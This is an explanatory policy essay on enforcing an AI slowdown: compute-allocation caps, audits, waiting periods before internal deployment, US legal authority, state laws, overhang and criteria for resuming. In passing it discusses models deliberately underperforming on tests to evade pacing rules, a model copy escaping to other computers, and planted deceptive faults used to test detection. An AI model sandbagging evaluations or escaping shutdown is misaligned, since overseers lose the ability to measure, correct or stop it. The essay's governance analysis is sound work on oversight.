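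The companies' conduct in 2026 offers very few cases to judge by. OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents had done damage, and held back some work on Astra because of what the model might be able to do. The two decisions overlapped and involved much of the same security work, so they are closer to one case than two. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. This suggests that a company may do either more or less than it has promised in writing.

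These stops happened at two companies within about five months. Each company chose what to stop and decided when it was safe to resume. Neither is known to have lost its place at the frontier because of a stop. OpenAI's largest run may have stayed on hold longer than the other work, but the company did not say in August when the run would start.

The promises date back to 2018, but no company has clearly reached a condition for a long pause and then had to choose whether to follow through. Anthropic rewrote its condition as its models were getting close to it. OpenAI came closest with Astra, where the condition concerned hacking and the company was satisfied with its safeguards within a month. Outsiders can't tell from the dates whether OpenAI solved the problem quickly or set the standard too low.

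This record suggests that a company will accept a few weeks' delay to fix a danger it can see, especially after an embarrassing failure. A pause near human level would require it to stop for months or years just as its models were becoming most valuable, which no company has yet done. The decision might also have to rest on a measurement as ambiguous as Anthropic's estimate that AI had almost doubled its pace.

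## How a slowdown could be enforced, and what happens when it ends

A slowdown of a year or more would probably need a government that could order it and inspectors who could tell whether companies obeyed.

### Four rules for one country

The simplest rule the AI Futures Project proposed in August would let companies use their chips only to serve customers during a pause. Auditors would have to confirm that the work on every running chip came from outside customers. A company could try to get around the rule by having another firm produce training data with its model, then buying the data to use after the pause. It could also store customers' conversations and train on them later. The group would ban both practices and give auditors the same access as privileged employees to look for them.

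Auditors would learn little from monitoring chip use alone. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out that this uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. To tell the two apart, auditors would also have to trace who sent each request and where the answers went.

The second rule sets minimum shares, such as 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. A company could label capability research as safety research, but it would then have to publish the results and most of the code, which would help its competitors. The group would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it. However, researchers might keep their best models and methods out of safety projects to avoid revealing them, which would make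 those projects less useful.

The government would adjust the shares according to how fast models improved, which would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on tests. Auditors could check for this by briefly training a model on the test tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared.

Such a rule must also specify who gives up computing power for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that taking it from customers early on would reduce the risk almost as much as the best rule he tested that also cut capability research.

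Under the third rule, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to know what staff used each model for and when its training ended. The end date can be unclear because companies often keep adjusting a model after the main training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Wang, 2026) suggests starting the waiting period when the company sends an auditor a short fingerprint of the model's weights. If the company later changed the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match and the waiting period would start again.

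A fingerprint doesn't stop a company from having an outside firm do the research with the company's newest model and pass back the results. The company could also use a competitor's model, as Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

Under the fourth rule, several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap it at an average of about 1% a month for each company. The 1% figure comes from the group's estimate that careful regulation could cut the total risk to around 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. If the rule extended that period to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, so the monthly limit would have to fall as the slowdown lengthened.

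Even a limit of 1% a month is very high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate.

Companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates against a company it disliked. The method of combining estimates would matter too. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, the average is almost 1.9% and the company would have to slow down, but the middle estimate is 0.5%, which would let it continue. In August the group considered a rule based on such risk estimates ideal if a government could run it well. By Lifland's December response to Amodei, the group preferred to limit computing power for now.

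### Counting what the chips do

Under the group's November proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), companies would first disclose how they use their computing power and let an outside auditor check the figures. They would then move computing power away from capability research.

To prepare a disclosure, a company logs every job on its chips, including who started it and how long it ran. It converts the hours into a common unit, because new chips do more work per hour than old ones. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capability research, which removes one easy way to cheat. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

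The table shows the proposal's example of a company before and after it moves computing power.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| capability research | 64% | 19% |
| serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| research that doesn't make models more capable | 4% | 11% |
| idle | 7% | 7% |

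In this example capability work falls from 66% to 20%. The main proposal would cap it at 15%.

Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the work that the company says doesn't improve capabilities. If a tenth of that work were really capability research, a sample of 30 would include some of it about 96% of the time. But someone would still have to recognise it from the description. Some customers also forbid the company to keep their data, so auditors can't read what those customers asked a model to do.

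In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, considers limits of this kind fairly easy to game (Leicht, 2026). Larsen and Dean agree that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using the permitted 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

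Lifland argues that nearly every other rule depends on these disclosures too. A regulator that forbids a training run or requires monitoring of every AI agent has to know that a company isn't using unmonitored chips to break the rule.

### How a cap becomes a year

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a longer slowdown.

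The AI Futures Project makes such estimates by simulating AI progress at full speed and again under a rule, then comparing the dates. Less computing power means smaller training runs, fewer experiments and fewer AI systems doing research. A LessWrong analysis of a tenfold cut in computing power describes two assumptions behind this kind of calculation: that better methods become harder to find as software improves, and that training is one continuous run that never restarts from scratch. Companies sometimes do restart, which takes much longer with fewer chips, so the real delay would probably be somewhat longer than calculated.

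A rough calculation shows why the answer is about a year. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of when to pause. Cutting the share for capability work from 66% to 15% leaves the company with as much computing power for that work as it would otherwise have had some months earlier:

log₂(66 ÷ 15) × 6 months ≈ 13 months.

The company also keeps everything it learned before the cap, so if progress depends only on computing power, the delay is at most 13 months. Human researchers would shorten the delay, because the cap doesn't limit their work. If computing power grew by 180% a year instead, the maximum would be about 17 months.

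The calculation also shows that a cap set at a fixed share becomes less restrictive as the company's total computing power grows. After 13 months, the company would have as much computing power for capability research as it had before the cap. To hold that amount constant, the government would have to halve the permitted share every six months.

Slowing the growth of computing power would have a more lasting effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that length had been doubling every four months, it would double every eight months while the slowdown lasted.

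A waiting period before companies may use new models for research takes longer to have an effect than a cap on research compute. Gould and Bostock (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to test the shortest wait Amodei proposed, and found that it would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months. Lifland and Dean (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026) would ideally combine both measures, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect once AI does most of the research.

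### Who could order a slowdown

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, could prevent companies from agreeing on a cap among themselves, even for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

Under antitrust law, each company may still slow down on its own, and Congress could exempt safety agreements between companies. The Defense Production Act already protects some agreements that the government approves, and the government used it during the Covid pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. But a court might not accept that the Act covers an agreement to develop less AI.

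The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already order a slowdown. A commenter on its proposals disagreed, because no existing law mentions limits on training or computing power. A president might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court has already ruled 6–3 that the president cannot use it to impose tariffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct the use of scarce resources, but its purpose is to increase production. The commenter is not a legal authority, but it is reasonable to doubt that courts would let a president use either law to order a slowdown.

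By one estimate, an agency would need 12 to 24 months to write a rule, and a single judge could then suspend it. If Congress first had to pass a new law, the whole process might take four to six years. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to automate AI research in 2027.

Congress can move much faster in an emergency, as another reader replied. It authorised military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It could also write a cap into law instead of waiting for an agency to choose one. But Congress usually acts this quickly only after a disaster, and the first AI disaster might be irreversible.

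Leicht expects frightened politicians to slow AI down whether or not good rules are ready. Without such rules, he thinks, officials might shut down a lab or two, or call in the chief executives and tell them to stop. A company might obey such an order for a while but later challenge it in court, and competitors would have little reason to trust that everyone was obeying.

### What the laws and promises cover now

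On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might use, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, and neither deadline limits the pace of development.

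Auditors can do little if a company can revoke their access. Another AI Futures Project reader noted that METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it just when an audit was about to delay training.

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Rozen (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the Department of Homeland Security could intervene when a model did something risky that its developer had not intended. The government would then have a clear power to act in an emergency like OpenAI's. But someone would first have to notice the emergency, and the company couldn't switch off a copy that had escaped to other computers.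 Shutting down one model also wouldn't stop developers from working on the next.

Three states have passed laws that apply to the largest AI developers. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | Main requirements | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
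| New York (RAISE Act) | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

These laws help outsiders see what companies are doing, but they don't cap computing power or make companies wait before using a new model. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

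SB 27, a bill that California state senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December, would go much further. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research. The bill doesn't yet set the level of the cap or the length of the wait. From July 2027, a state agency could also slow progress in other ways.

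Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, but in *Analyzing SB 27* they found a large loophole. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and methods improve so fast that a new model just below that threshold could probably beat the older, larger models that the waiting period allows. Independent checks of the companies' figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. The group forecasts that AI will have automated AI research by then.

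### What builds up during a pause

Participants in the 2023 debate worried that hardware would keep improving during a pause and allow one large jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Researchers call this build-up an overhang, and it can include better methods as well as chips.

Suppose again that computing power doubles every six months and that better methods cut the amount a given model needs by two-thirds a year. The size of the jump then depends on what the rule stops.

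| What stops for a year | Growth in chips | Gain from methods | Training power available afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| large training runs | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times |
| training runs and capability research | 4 times | none | 4 times |
| training runs, capability research and chip purchases | none | none | unchanged |

At full speed, a company would also have gained a factor of 12 over the year, but in smaller steps. To avoid a sudden burst, Lifland would slow research on methods as well as training runs. He adds that China could steal the unused methods during the pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses don't give people the most time at the levels of capability that matter most. It proposes limiting computing power for research in stages.

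A longer pause leaves more to catch up on. If only training runs stop for two years, the same assumptions give a factor of 144. The AI Futures Project calls idle computing power "dry tinder" because very rapid progress could follow if an international agreement held for years and then collapsed.

A government could prevent much of the jump by keeping a cap on the share of chips used for capability work when the pause ended. If a company had used 66% of its chips for that work before the pause and had four times as many chips afterward, a 15% cap would leave it with slightly less computing power for capability work than it had before. The other 85% could serve customers, monitor AI agents and support safety research. Accumulated chips are therefore dangerous mainly if the rules let companies move them all to capability research at once.

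### Resuming in a worse position

Leicht supports preparing for a slowdown but thinks halting AI and restarting later from a worse position would be a blunder. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critical reply, says he considers the present situation fairly good because few chips are sitting unused, several developers are competing, and democracies control the supply of advanced chips. The reply objects that he treats a pause as if it would replace the present situation with a random one, which would be a bad trade if the present one is better than average.

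Chip factories take years to build, so democracies would probably still control most of the chip supply after a one-year pause. A decade is long enough for China to build its own supply and for different companies to take the lead. Leicht's objection is therefore much stronger against the decades-long halt that Yudkowsky wants than against a one-year pause.

The shortage of unused chips can also be a reason to pause early. If companies will have far more chips in three years, a pause that starts then will leave them with more to use when it ends.

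### When to start again

In a post from around the start of December, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine these limits, including one on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They think a perplexity limit would help but that companies could game it, for example by training a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit.

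The milestone is harder to define. Inspectors could secretly train faults into a set of models, such as a habit of deceiving users under rare conditions, and ask researchers to find them. If the researchers found all 30 of 30 such faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. To show that they missed fewer than 1%, they would have to find about 300 in a row. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of fault that inspectors know how to plant, in models weaker than the ones developers want to build next.

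This is much better evidence for taking a small step than for building superintelligence. After a year in which only training runs had stopped, a regulator could let companies double their models' training power four times instead of using the twelvefold increase at once. With two months of tests after each doubling, companies would catch up in about eight months. The regulator could stop them again if the results got worse.

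If a pause ends only when there is evidence that resuming is safe, companies have a reason to do the research that would produce that evidence. If they know it will end on a fixed date, they can wait. *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* argues that a plan to do the safety science during a pause would fail. One reader replied that the necessary steps looked achievable with enough political will, and that he or she expected people to want to resume once they had real reason to trust the AI.

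Companies would also have a strong reason to exaggerate their results, so they shouldn't judge those results themselves. A regulator could appoint the testers and keep the tests secret. But a regulator will take the blame for a disaster and get little credit for a cure that arrives sooner, so it may ask for more proof than anyone can provide. Elected politicians can weigh what would be lost by waiting, but companies can lobby them more easily.

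The law also has to specify what happens if the evidence is unclear, as it probably will be. The pause may never end, as Barnett feared, if companies must prove that the next model is safe. But if the government must prove that it is dangerous, development will resume whenever the testers can't agree.
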